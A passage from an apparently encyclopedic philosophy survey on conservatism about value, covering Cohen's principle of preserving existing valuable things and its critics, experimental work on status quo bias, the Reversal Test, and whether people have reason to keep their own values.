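Sass sets out how a consequentialist, who thinks people should always bring about the most value, can accept many of Cohen's verdicts by denying that the old thing is less valuable. Something can be valuable for its own sake partly because of its history and rarity. For example, the pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be more valuable than an identical pen. The traditions of All Souls may be valuable too, and they may raise morale, so updating them could leave less value overall. On this view, a parish deciding whether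 to replace its old screen should count everything good about each screen, including the old one's age and the pleasure it gives visitors, and choose the one with more value in total.

A conservative could stipulate that the new screen is better even when everything is counted. But the consequentialist can answer that anyone who still wants to keep the old one values it more than the stipulation allows.

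Sass thinks something is left over, because people may have stronger reason to preserve a thing than to create it. Suppose a town must choose between keeping its cathedral and clearing the site for a theme park. It may seem right to keep the cathedral. Now suppose the town has no cathedral and must choose between building one very like it and building the theme park. Sass adds that the theme park would need so many permits that it would open only when the new cathedral had acquired the same historical significance. Even so, it may seem right to choose the theme park. Sass gives some illustrative weights for a pair of reasons like these:

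| | Reason to create it | Reason to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 90 | 98 |
| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

With these weights, the town should build a theme park rather than a cathedral (95 against 90), but should not demolish a cathedral to build a theme park (98 against 95). Whether this is a problem for consequentialists depends on which column measures value. The theme park is 5 points better if value is measured by the reason to create, and 1 point better if it is measured by the average of the two columns. Either way, the town should keep the less valuable thing. But if value is measured by the reason to preserve, the cathedral is more valuable, and keeping it is no problem for consequentialists. Sass finds this last option unintuitive, because consequentialists usually focus on what to bring about.

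Sass explains the asymmetry by respect for cultural and historical heritage. Pulling down a war memorial to make room for a theme park would disrespect the dead in a way that choosing to build a smaller memorial in the first place would not. He also suggests that staying in touch with one's heritage is a virtue. Both explanations make his conservatism narrower than Cohen's, since they apply only to valuable things that belong to an existing heritage, such as the cathedral. A consequentialist could perhaps count disrespect as a bad part of an outcome, but Sass thinks this would make her theory less simple.

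His other evidence is about regret. When an artist paints over a good picture to make a great one, an art lover may reasonably weep for the first picture, but colleagues would worry about an executive who wept for an old office after moving to a slightly better one. These examples suggest that some losses remain losses even when the replacement is better. They don't show that the artist should have kept the first picture, and few people would think he should have.

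The consequentialist would count the age and beauty of the screen in the sealed crypt even though nobody is attached to it, and would replace it if the new one were worth more in total. Sass's reason for keeping the screen depends on whether it puts people in touch with their past, so the reason is weaker for an object nobody knows about. Both views favour replacing something when the replacement is much better. Sass says a critical new hospital should usually take precedence over a very historic building, although the town would still have reason to regret the loss.

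### An extra value for existing things

In his review of Cohen's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Ralf Bader asks whether the principle is about which outcomes are better or about how people ought to respond to existing things. On the first reading, an existing thing has additional value because it exists. On the second, people ought to respond to existing things in a certain way, regardless of how much value those things add to the total. Cohen often wrote as if he meant the second, but Bader thinks he meant the first. Cohen wanted his bias to be compatible with consequentialism. He also thought that large gains could outweigh it and that it could guide a choice between saving one thing and saving another.

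On this reading, an existing thing x has its intrinsic value plus a bonus, written Δ(x). Replacing x with y is an improvement only if

y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose the parish's old screen is worth 10, the new one would be worth 13, and the bonus for any existing screen is 5. The gain of 3 is smaller than the bonus, so the parish should keep the old screen.

Bader points out that the new screen will also get a bonus once it exists. If the parish makes the exchange anyway, it loses 10 + 5 = 15 and ends up with 13 + 5 = 18. It should dread the change beforehand and be pleased about it afterwards. Letting the parish count the new screen's bonus in advance would remove this inconsistency, but the two bonuses would cancel out, leaving no bias.

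The bonus can also make a mistake permanent. If the parish could have a third screen worth 17, it should choose that one, because the gain of 7 is larger than the bonus. But if it wrongly chooses the screen worth 13, it should not correct the mistake, because moving from 13 to 17 gains only 4, which is less than the bonus. Similarly, a parish that can improve its screen only 4 points at a time, and judges each step separately, should never begin, even if ten steps would add 40 points.

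Bader also considers existing bad things. If an ugly church screen worth −10 gets a penalty of 5 for existing, it counts as −15, so replacing it with one worth −13 looks like an improvement. The new screen then counts as −18, so replacing it with one worth −16 looks like another improvement, even though each replacement makes the church uglier. Cohen could avoid this by giving existing bad things no penalty, but then he would have to explain why existence makes a difference only to good things.

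The result also depends on how the bonus grows with value. Suppose the bonus is a tenth of the square of a thing's value. A carving worth 10 then counts as 20, while two carvings worth 6 apiece count as 19.2 together. If the parish can save only the single carving or the pair from a fire, it should save the single carving, even though the pair has more intrinsic value.

Cohen extended his bias to things that don't exist yet but will exist whatever anyone does. Bader argues that this threatens the idea of particular value. If a particular new screen is certain to replace the old one, both have the bonus and there is no special reason for regret. It would be odd if regret became appropriate merely because the parish could choose between two new screens. But if having that choice doesn't make regret appropriate, then it matters only that some screen will stand there, not which one.

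These problems lead Bader to prefer a duty-based view, on which existing things have a status that people must respect. Cohen wanted to avoid treating things as dispensable containers of value, but adding a bonus still treats the old screen as a container, with slightly more value in it.

The bonus does not depend on anyone's feelings, so even the screen in the sealed crypt has it. A much better replacement is preferable once the gain exceeds the bonus. A duty to respect the screen could also apply when nobody is attached to it, but it is harder to say when a better replacement would override that duty, because a status is not an amount that can be subtracted from a gain.

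### Features that warrant keeping a thing

In *Warrants to conserve*, Stanhope (2021) looks for a simpler explanation of why people should not, as a rule, sacrifice existing valuable things. He finds four explanations in Cohen's discussion, criticises three and develops the fourth. He calls the result "deflationary" because it involves only one sub-type of value. On this account, certain features of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly warrant conserving it. The quality of a screen's carving, for example, may itself be a reason to conserve the screen. Stanhope thinks this explanation does not depend on status quo bias, the disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one, and so does not have to defend that bias.

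This account would seem to protect the screen in the sealed crypt, because the carving is the same whether or not anyone is attached to the screen. It also seems to allow replacing the screen with a much better one, because the reason against sacrificing existing things is only a presumption. Slightly better replacements are harder cases. Fine carving can't be a reason to conserve a screen that doesn't exist yet, but it may well be a reason to make one. Anyone who wants to keep the old screen still has to show that the reason to conserve it is stronger than the reason to make the new one.

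### The pain of severed attachments

Quigley agrees with Cohen's utilitarian critic that attachment explains how people react to losing things, but he makes attachment the basis of value conservatism. People become familiar with a house, a car or a painting by paying attention to it over time, and they come to rely on its place in their lives. When they lose it, they usually grieve and need time before they are open to a replacement. This pain is a harm, so it is a reason to favour a thing somebody is attached to over one nobody is attached to.

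Quigley adapts this account from Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves being disposed to preserve it. Scheffler applies it only to things a person believes are valuable. Quigley drops this restriction, so the account covers Cohen's eraser. He also applies it to things that are gone. Suppose a developer pulls down a woman's childhood home and puts up a slightly better building. She has some reason to want the old house back, though this reason will fade as she gets used to the new one. Cohen's principle favours the new building because it is the one that exists. Cohen regarded this as a shortcoming.

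Quigley's account even applies to some things that have never existed. If someone has spent years designing her dream home, it seems better to build her that house than a quite different one of slightly greater value. This is a sensible view about gifts, but it has little to do with conserving anything, as Quigley largely accepts.

The account so far leaves open whether people should try to become less attached to things. It might be better to have fewer attachments if they make improvements painful to accept. Quigley replies with Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone who is always trying to improve her home, friendships and marriage may well be less happy than someone who is content with what she has, even if most of the improvements succeed. A moderate tendency to form attachments is therefore worth having.

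Quigley suggests two ways to model this tendency. In one, a conservative treats familiar things as, say, 1.2 times as valuable as they are. A screen worth 10 then counts as 12, so she would refuse a replacement worth 11 and accept one worth 13. He thinks a multiplier of 3 would be indefensible. In the other model, she doesn't compare what she has with alternatives until things get bad enough. This fits better with contentment, because much of the benefit of accepting what one has comes from not making the comparison. It also resembles Podgorski's view that a person may leave a question closed until she has a reason to open it.

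If nobody is attached to a thing, Quigley's account gives no distinctive reason to keep it. Nebel, who thinks that some things deserve preservation for their own sake, considers this a gap. Quigley answers that any reason people have to preserve distant planets is far from the everyday conservatism that Cohen wanted to explain. That fairly describes ordinary conservatives, but it abandons Cohen's claim that even outsiders should care, and it leaves no distinctive reason to preserve the screen in the sealed crypt.

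When a replacement is much better than what already exists, people should accept it, although their pain at the loss still counts. Quigley imagines that suburban housing turns out to be bad for distributive justice and for the climate. The residents formed their attachments innocently, and losing their way of life would harm them even if justice required it.

Since the reason depends largely on pain, it would weaken if the pain lessened. Suppose the parishioners could take a harmless drug that made them as fond of the new screen as they were of the old one. Their grief would then no longer be a reason against the replacement. They might refuse the drug because they don't want to become people who treat everything as replaceable, but accepting one new screen would hardly make them such people. Quigley concludes that his conservatism does not conflict with maximising value, because the pain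 of losing things and the benefits of being attached to them count toward the total. A utilitarian who rejects Cohen's principle could accept nearly all of this.

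## Telling good reasons for the status quo from bias

A parish that refuses to replace its carved screen may have one of the reasons that Cohen, Sass or Quigley describe, or it may simply prefer what it already has. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that simply preferring what one has can be rational, though many economists and philosophers assume it never is. He uses "status quo bias" without implying irrationality and asks when such a preference is justified.

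### Portfolios, mugs and coins

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) describes a questionnaire given to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. One question was about how to invest an inheritance. In the neutral version, the student chose between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the other versions, much of the inheritance was already in one of these four, and the student could leave it there or move it at insignificant cost. Each student saw only one version. In the neutral version, 32 per cent of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47 per cent when the bonds were the current investment and 21 per cent when one of the other options was.

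Some of these groups were very small, but the same order appeared in 46 of the 66 cases that the researchers compared. Pooling the results, they estimated that if a share N of people choose an option in the neutral version, then

share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83N.

If two options would otherwise split people evenly, about 59 per cent would choose whichever one was made the status quo. With four equally popular options, about 38 per cent would choose the status quo and about 21 per cent would choose each of the others.

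Students also put a price on moving between two office buildings, with the new landlord paying all moving costs. Those who started in the newer building wanted an average rent cut of 22.4 per cent to move to the older one. Those who started in the older building valued the difference between the buildings at only 10.1 per cent on the same basis.

These choices were hypothetical and unpaid. *Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes experiments with real goods. At Cornell University, the experimenters first ran markets in tokens that had a stated cash value for each student. The number of trades was within one of what economic theory predicts, so the students evidently understood the procedure. The experimenters then gave 22 coffee mugs to students in alternate seats. Because the mugs were handed out without regard to who liked them, about half, or 11, should have been traded.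 Four successive markets produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted at least $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay at most about $2.50.

Another experiment, with 77 students at Simon Fraser University, showed that the gap came mainly from the owners' high asking prices. Sellers, who had been given a mug, wanted a median of $7.12 for it, while buyers offered $2.87. A third group had no mug and chose, at each price, between a mug and the money. They switched to the money at $3.12, although they, like the sellers, would go home with either a mug or the cash.

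Kahneman and colleagues explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They also report an experiment in which students who had received a pen were more likely than others to choose it over two chocolate bars (56 per cent against 24), but did not rate it as more attractive. Owning the pen seemed to make it more painful to give up. If so, the owners had a reason of the kind Quigley describes for keeping it, though it is surprising that losing a pen they had only just received would pain them.

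Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, thinks a simpler principle than loss aversion can explain why people keep what they have. People need a motive to change anything, and their preferences are often too vague to supply one. He asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter from the Denver or the Philadelphia mint and being able to swap it, with no real effort, for one from the other mint. More than 85 per cent kept their coin. Loss aversion doesn't explain this, since swapping one quarter for another involves no loss. Nor is keeping the coin a mistake. Similarly, someone who finds every sum between $3 and $7 neither clearly better nor clearly worse than a mug has no motive to buy a mug for $4 or sell hers for $6.

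Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 questions with two online samples of 311 and 316 Americans. They found good support for the bias in the questions about a road-safety budget, an inheritance and a choice of college jobs, but little or none in the question about the colour of a new car. They suggest that a car buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer and knows what the result will be, whereas someone who changes jobs may expect to lose friends and face surprises. The effect was therefore weakest where people had the fewest good reasons to keep the status quo, which counts against citing these experiments as proof of irrationality.

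But unstated costs are unlikely to explain everything. The inheritance question ruled out significant taxes and fees, and people still favoured the current investment. Xiao and colleagues also describe a study of car insurance in two American states. In Pennsylvania, drivers had a full right to sue unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75 per cent kept it. In New Jersey, drivers had to pay extra for the full right, and only 20 per cent did. The right to sue is unlikely to have been worth so much more to Pennsylvanians.

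### The Reversal Test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect the irrational kind of status quo bias in ethical judgements. They accept that the mug owners may just have become attached to their mugs. But someone who judges whether a policy would have good consequences is supposed to do more than report what she likes.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Many people think the consequences would be bad overall, because cleverer people might get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. They ask these people whether it would then be good to lower intelligence. Most would presumably say no, which commits them to the odd view that any small change from the present level, up or down, would make things worse.

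In general, the test applies to someone who thinks that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad overall consequences. She should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If she thinks that would also be bad, she has to explain why no change to the parameter could improve matters. If she can't, there is reason to suspect her of status quo bias, because a parameter with a wide range of possible values usually has few local optima, values that are better than those just above and below them. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one.

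A person can pass the test without claiming that the present value is ideal. Nebel lists three considerations that often justify staying put:

- **Transition costs.** The metric system may be better than American measures, but switching to it might cost more than it is worth.
- **Uncertainty.** Someone who is happy with the only make of computer she has ever owned may not want to risk another.
- **Limits of deliberation.** A cyclist may take her usual route because comparing all the routes before every trip would be too much trouble.

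Bostrom and Ord argue that neither the disruption of a transition nor uncertainty about the results justifies opposing higher intelligence. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula, but only once, while the benefits would be permanent. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains, and people tend to overlook gains they cannot imagine. For example, early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music.

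They also consider an appeal to evolution. The human heart is probably close to the best size relative to the body, because natural selection would have removed worse ones. This argument is weaker for intelligence. Large brains had greater drawbacks when food was scarce and birth was dangerous, and abstract thought is far more useful in modern life than it was on the savanna.

The appeal to evolution points to a wider limit on the test. If something has already adjusted a parameter, its present value is no coincidence. A baker who objects to both a hotter and a cooler oven can explain that she has tried the other temperatures. Clarke (2016) also thinks the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they miss one way of passing it. And the test requires something that can go up or down, so it doesn't apply to the parish's choice between two screens, neither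 of which is the opposite of the other.

Bostrom and Ord's Double Reversal Test is meant for people who appeal to transition costs. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists can offset the damage with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, and it seems right to use it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before it came unless they do something. Should they add fresh poison to the water to prevent this?

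Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to add fresh poison to stop intelligence from rising. They argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it would also have been good to raise it if there had never been any poison, since the result is the same. Schools would need new curricula in both cases, so someone who thinks such disruptions outweigh the benefits ought to favour adding the fresh poison.

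The same reasoning can be applied to other parameters. We can imagine people making a change to offset a natural process that later stops. If they shouldn't then reverse the change, it would probably have been good to make it even without that process.

The example's weakness is that people may object to adding poison because it is poison, whatever they think of the consequences. Keeping intelligence at its current level also requires action in the example, while letting it rise does not. Psychologists have found that people judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful omissions, so a bias towards doing nothing could produce the answer Bostrom and Ord want.

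### Whether desires can condemn the bias

Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference rational. On objective theories, a person has reason to prefer one outcome to another because of what the outcomes are like. On subjective theories, she has reason to have a preference only if having it would help her fulfil her other preferences. Subjective theories are influential in economics, where many people regard status quo bias as irrational. Nebel argues that these positions conflict, because a subjective theory gives no plausible grounds for calling the bias irrational.

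A subjectivist could appeal to what a person would prefer if she knew all the relevant facts, thought clearly and chose effective means to her ends. This deals with some cases, such as that of a man who may stay in a badly paid job only because he doesn't know what else he could get. But experiments have found the bias even when people seem to know as much about the alternatives as about the current option. The subjectivist could add that an ideal agent would not know which option is current. That would remove the bias, but only by assuming that the status quo is irrelevant, which is what the subjectivist had to show. Nebel compares this to calling a desire for lots of coffee irrational because ideal agents, by stipulation, don't drink coffee.

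The other strategy is to call the bias arbitrary. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over a few minutes of slight pain on another day. This preference looks arbitrary, and Parfit explains this by saying that no fact about the two pains counts in favour of it. A subjectivist needs a different account of arbitrariness, because she denies that facts about outcomes give people reasons in this way.

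A subjectivist might say that a preference is arbitrary if it depends on an artificial category, such as emeralds that are either green and observed before the year 3000 or blue and observed after it. Nebel replies with the example of a woman whose greatest aim is to count negatively charged particles. Negative charge is as natural a category as any, yet her aim still seems arbitrary. "What exists now" is also no more artificial than "what is good for me", so a subjectivist who ruled out status quo bias for this reason would have to rule out self-interest too.

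Perhaps the arbitrary origin of the status quo is what matters. Nebel tests this with a case he calls Traffic Genie. Suppose that British lawmakers originally chose the left side of the road as arbitrarily as if they had tossed a coin. A genie now offers Parliament a switch to the right with no transition costs. The road signs will reverse by magic, and drivers will wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because it is the status quo.

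The arbitrary origin of driving on the left doesn't explain why preferring it seems arbitrary. If left-handed people had chosen the left because of a superstition that nobody now believes, the choice would have had a motive, but Parliament would still have no reason to stick with it. In general, you can't tell from how a practice began whether there is a reason for it today. Nebel concludes that preferring the left seems arbitrary because nothing about driving on the left is worth preserving for its own sake. Only an objective theorist can give that explanation.

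Some subjectivists would accept this result and permit the bias, but they could still criticise many people who have it. When students in the 1988 experiments noticed how a question was framed, they said the framing should not make much difference. If a student doesn't want her choices to depend on such labels, her bias frustrates that preference. But this criticism doesn't apply to someone who is content to favour whatever is current, so Nebel seems right that subjectivists cannot condemn the bias as such.

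### A reason that depends on the thing existing

Some objective theorists accept Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things. If Cohen is right, Nebel argues, some preferences for the status quo are fully rational. So objective theorists may not have an easier task in identifying bias, even though being current doesn't make something good.

The argument depends on separating what motivates a preference from what justifies it. The parishioners may prefer the old screen because it is the one they have, and they would not prefer it if it were only a plan. But on Cohen's view, they would then also lose their reason to preserve it. So a preference can depend on what is current and still respond to a real reason, even though being current is not itself that reason.

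Nebel illustrates the reason with the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten children. Job had reason to prefer that his first family survive, however good the second one was. Cohen holds that people should respond similarly to other valuable things, because losing one is worse than failing to gain another of equal value. If Cohen is right, loss aversion is sometimes correct.

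This gives opponents of raising intelligence another answer to the Reversal Test. They can say that raising or lowering it would damage existing ways of life that are worth preserving. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because the benefits of greater intelligence may still outweigh the damage.

Critics of status quo bias usually say people should ignore sunk costs, the money and effort they have already spent. Nebel notes that the philosopher Thomas Kelly disagreed in 2004. If Kelly is right, a parish that has spent ten years restoring its screen may have a further reason to keep it. Cohen's principle doesn't depend on this, since it also covers a valuable screen the parish has never spent anything on.

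Cohen denied that his principle was an example of status quo bias. He said that Bostrom and Ord were discussing the value of consequences, whereas he rejected the view that this alone determines what people should do. Nebel thinks the test can still apply to the principle, because acting rightly can itself make an outcome better. Suppose two strangers are drowning, and a man can save them only by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. Fewer people would die if he took it, but Nebel finds it plausible that the outcome is better overall if he leaves it with her, because he then acts rightly. In the same way, rightly preserving a valuable thing could add to the value of the outcome. Consequentialists will reject this, since they think whether an act is right depends on how good its outcome is.

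According to Nebel, the philosophers Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu also suspect that Cohen's conservatism manifests status quo bias. Nebel agrees, so the remaining dispute is over whether the bias discredits Cohen's principle. If the principle is true, the bias is sometimes rational. But a critic can reply that if people find the principle attractive only because they have the bias, its appeal is poor evidence that it is true. Nebel offers no new argument for the principle, so he has no independent answer to this objection.

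The experiments give the critic some support. People favoured mugs they had just received and investments they had merely imagined, and hardly anyone thinks these deserve preservation for their own sake. If the same disposition makes people want to keep a cathedral, they might want to keep it even if it were worthless. Nebel counts a preference as rational only when it responds to the reason for preserving something valuable. One way to check is to ask whether the preference would disappear if the thing had no such value. A woman who wants to keep the old screen but would happily accept the genie's offer passes this check. If she would also refuse the genie's offer, she may be right about the screen only by luck.

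An example from Samuelson and Zeckhauser shows how hard this is to apply. The West German government once had to move a small town to mine the lignite underneath. Planners suggested scores of layouts, and the townspeople chose one remarkably like the old town's winding layout. Samuelson and Zeckhauser present this as status quo bias, since the old layout was probably inefficient. But Cohen's principle covers traditions as well as objects, so if the layout was a valuable part of the town's life, people had a reason to keep it. They weren't responding to that reason if they would have copied any centuries-old layout, however bad, and we can't tell from their choice alone whether they would have.

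### Preferring whichever one has

Even a justified bias seems to lead to inconsistency. If existing things get a bonus in value, as in Bader's reading of Cohen, a parish prefers its old screen to a slightly better new one, but would prefer the new one if somebody swapped them overnight. Yet nobody can rationally prefer x to y and also y to x.

The usual solution comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who describe preferences as relative to a reference point. Writing ≻ₓ for a person's preferences when she has x, and ≻ᵧ for her preferences when she has y, we can say that

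x ≻ₓ y and y ≻ᵧ x.

She has only one of these two rankings at a time, so she never contradicts herself. A trader also can't exploit her the way he could exploit the job seeker, whose preferences are circular. He could charge the job seeker a small fee for each swap until she was back in the job she started with. The parish would refuse to swap in either direction, so it loses only the improvements it turns down.

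Schick (1999), in *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value*, asks whether it is irrational to value things as gains or losses from the status quo. As Nebel describes Schick's view, people value outcomes under a particular understanding of them. Someone who has some candy prefers "candy when I have candy" to "a mug when I have candy". If she has a mug instead, she compares "candy when I have a mug" with "a mug when I have a mug". These are different options from the first pair, so her preferences in the two cases don't conflict.

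Nebel objects that this would excuse almost any effect of wording. In a well-known experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent of people when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22 per cent when it was described as leaving 400 to die. If "200 are saved" and "400 die" count as different outcomes, this reversal is consistent too. To prevent that, Schick needs a theory of which differences matter, and Nebel thinks it has to be an objective one.

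The economist Michael Mandler, whose view Nebel also summarises, explains the bias by incomplete preferences. Suppose a woman cannot rank a cottage against a flat in town. She doesn't think they are equally good, because adding a garage to the cottage would not make her prefer it to the flat. She does prefer the cottage with a garage to the cottage without one. If she swaps the cottage with a garage for the flat, and later swaps the flat for the plain cottage, she ends up worse off than she began, although she never accepted anything she ranked below what she had. She can avoid this by moving only when she thinks the alternative is at least as good as what she has.

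With this policy she keeps whichever she has, the cottage or the flat, and her preferences never change. The policy also fits Gal's account of the mugs, whose owners may have had no clear preference between a mug and $5. It doesn't require existing things to deserve preservation, so it could justify keeping a worthless object that is hard to compare with the alternatives. But it gives less help to someone who has to repair inconsistent preferences, because she can't keep them all. If she can't rank the possible repairs, the policy doesn't tell her which to choose.

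Nebel tentatively suggests that the status quo may also help people whose comparisons form a cycle. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that "better than" itself may not be transitive. Two years of terrible torture seem better than four years of very slightly milder torture, and those four years seem better than eight years that are slightly milder still. After enough steps, the outcome is a very long life with one extra mosquito bite a month. Each step seems to make things worse, but the mosquito bites seem better than the two years of torture.

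If Temkin is right, there may be no overall ranking of the options. Nebel proposes that people could instead compare each option with the status quo and choose the one that improves on it most. A committee filling a vacancy could do this, even if every applicant seemed worse than some other applicant. The job seeker could too. If she is out of work and the archive job would improve on unemployment the most, she should take it, although she would still prefer the clinic job.

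This method works only if she uses it once. When she works in the archive, that job is her status quo, and only the clinic improves on it. When she works in the clinic, only the bakery is an improvement, and when she works in the bakery, only the archive is. If she compares her options with the status quo each time she reconsiders, she will keep changing jobs until she changes one of her preferences.

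## Reasons for keeping one's own values

If merely having a preference were a reason to keep it, the job seeker would have that reason for all three of her conflicting preferences, so it wouldn't help her choose which to give up. But it might give her a reason to keep everything else she cares about while she resolves the conflict. It would also matter to people whose values are consistent, such as the violinist who refuses the drug that would turn her love of music into a love of gardening.

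If the violinist refuses because music is wonderful, she is giving a reason for anybody to love music, including people who have never cared for it. To be conservative about her own values, she has to claim that already loving music gives her a further reason to go on loving it.

### Arguments borrowed from epistemology

Defenders of epistemic conservatism appeal to forgotten evidence, the lack of a standpoint outside one's own beliefs, and the effort of reconsidering. Whether these arguments also apply to values depends partly on what values are. Objectivists hold that a person's values can be accurate or mistaken, which subjectivists deny.

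In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn distinguishes extrinsic preferences, which depend on beliefs about what leads to what, from intrinsic ones. New information can make it rational to change an extrinsic preference. Most people, he says, think intrinsic preferences are given, so that it is neither rational nor irrational to change them, and those who criticise intrinsic preferences usually treat the dispute as moral. Spohn believes that changes in intrinsic preferences can be rational or irrational, but he concedes this is a minority view.

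Suppose a man has always refused to borrow money and no longer remembers why. If he refuses because he once saw good evidence that debt ruins people, his refusal depends on a belief. He may keep that belief under the same conditions as the retired teacher may keep her belief about the treaty's date. Objectivists and subjectivists can agree about this.

Suppose a man cares about independence, in the sense of owing nobody anything, for its own sake. An objectivist can treat this value much like a remembered fact, because the man may once have seen clearly what is good about independence. If he is more likely to care about something when it is good, his caring about independence is some evidence that it is good. A subjectivist thinks there was no such fact for him to see. She can say only that he may once have worked out how independence fits with the other things he wants, and that relying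 on the result saves him from working it out again, though this becomes a worse idea as his other wants change.

Both sides can accept the first step of the argument from the lack of an outside standpoint. People criticise a value by appealing to other values, so somebody who discarded all of hers would have nothing left to appeal to. For an objectivist, the argument then has the same gap as it has for beliefs, because a person's starting values could have standing because she is sensitive to what is good, rather than because she holds them.

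Subjectivism doesn't avoid the gap. On a subjectivist view, there is no independent standard that a person's present values could fail to meet, but the same is true of any values that replaced them. After taking the drug, the violinist would judge her life by her love of gardening, and nothing outside her values could show that she was wrong. She has to deliberate with the values she has now, but it doesn't follow that she should still have them next year.

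Reconsidering values takes time and effort whether or not values can be true. Nobody can rethink her career, her friendships and her politics every morning, so Podgorski's default of leaving a question closed seems at least as sensible for values as for beliefs. But this gives the violinist little reason to keep her values, because the drug would change them without any effort on her part.

### Reasons to value something and reasons to want to value it

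Saving effort is a benefit of keeping a value, and philosophers disagree about whether such benefits are reasons to value anything. Nebel uses Derek Parfit's distinction between object-given reasons for an attitude, which come from what the attitude is about, and state-given reasons, which come from the benefits of having it. Evidence that a bridge is safe is an object-given reason to believe it is safe. If this belief would calm a nervous driver, that is a state-given reason, which Nebel thinks can make it rational only to *want* to believe the bridge is safe.

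The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a short child who wants to be the world's best basketball player and a bad singer who hopes to be the best opera singer. They would probably be happier with other ambitions. Nebel agrees that this may make it rational for them to want to change their preferences. But it doesn't show that the lives they would then prefer are better for them than the lives they first hoped for.

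The same distinction applies to keeping a value. Stable plans and peace of mind are benefits of continuing to love music, but they don't make music more worth loving, so on Parfit's view they aren't reasons to love it. They can still give the violinist good reasons to act, for instance to refuse the drug or to practise when her enthusiasm is low. Her decision about the drug is a decision about how to act, so she may not need any other kind of reason.

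According to the subjectivists Nebel describes, the only possible reasons for having a preference are the benefits of having it. This makes it easier to defend keeping one's values, but only while having them is beneficial.

### Caring as something worth preserving

Cohen's principle could provide another kind of reason. It protects valuable things, so it protects the violinist's love of music if that love is itself valuable. Such a love is plausibly valuable when it has shaped someone's character for decades or sustains a whole way of life, but this is much less plausible for a fondness for one brand of soup.

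On this argument, she has a reason to keep her love of music because it is valuable, not because it is hers. Other people would also have some reason to want it to survive, just as outsiders have a reason to preserve a medieval screen. If the drug offered her a love worth much more, that greater value could outweigh the reason for keeping the old one.

Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing might seem to provide a more direct argument. As Quigley explains it, Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from judging it to be valuable. A man who dislikes opera can judge an opera house to be valuable, but its closure wouldn't disappoint him the way losing his favourite concert venue would. Valuing something, in Scheffler's sense, means being attached to it, which includes being disposed to preserve it.

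But this is a disposition to preserve what a person values, not her valuing of it. Someone attached to an opera house wants it to survive. She isn't similarly attached to her own love of opera unless she values that too, though she may want to keep it so that she will go on defending the building. The woman who could save a street of old houses by becoming a property developer should take the job if she is attached only to the houses.

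Quigley's own argument, that it is painful to lose what we are attached to, is weaker here than it was for screens and houses. A woman who loses her childhood home grieves because she still loves it. If the violinist took the drug, she would stop loving music, so she probably wouldn't grieve for it afterwards, though she might dread the change beforehand.

### Preferences shaped by what people can get

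People often come to prefer what they are likely to get, and philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Amartya Sen warned that oppressed people may adjust their desires to cope, and gave the examples of "the hopeless beggar" and "the dominated housewife". In an extreme case, a woman might come to prefer being dominated. If having a preference were a good reason to keep it, she would have a good reason to keep this one.

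According to Nebel, the philosopher Dale Dorsey claims that such preferences have no authority over a person's well-being, meaning that preferring something doesn't make it better for her. Dorsey explains this by arguing that these preferences manifest status quo bias. Nebel accepts the claim but not the explanation. He thinks the properties of domination give the housewife reason not to want it, so her preference is irrational, and irrational preferences have no authority. This explanation requires an objective theory of what people have reason to prefer.

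Dorsey has another case that this answer doesn't cover. Erin wanted to be a great dancer rather than a great painter, and she spent years training. After a lot of rejection and failure, she took up painting. To avoid further frustration and regret, she changed her preferences, and she now prefers the life of a great painter. Dorsey denies that this makes being a great painter better for her, all things considered. He can't say that she now prefers something objectively worse, because a great painter's life doesn't seem worse than a great dancer's.

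Dorsey relies instead on a principle he calls Independence, which says that whether one outcome would be better for someone than another doesn't depend on which is more likely to happen. Nebel replies that this rules out uncontroversially good reasons for keeping things as they are, such as transition costs. He also objects that the principle would alienate people from their own attitudes. Nebel wonders whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. To live the athlete's life, he would need far more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy. He sees no reason to ignore what he actually cares about when comparing the two lives, and he finds it plausible that his present attitudes affect which is better for him.

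This objection may read too much into Independence. A person can love philosophy without any prospect of doing it, so the principle doesn't obviously require Nebel to disregard his love of it. It applies more clearly to attitudes that people have because of what is likely, such as Erin's.

Even if Nebel is right about alienation, his point doesn't give anyone a reason to keep her attitudes. It allows her attitudes to affect which life is better for her while she has them, so it favoured dancing when Erin loved dancing.

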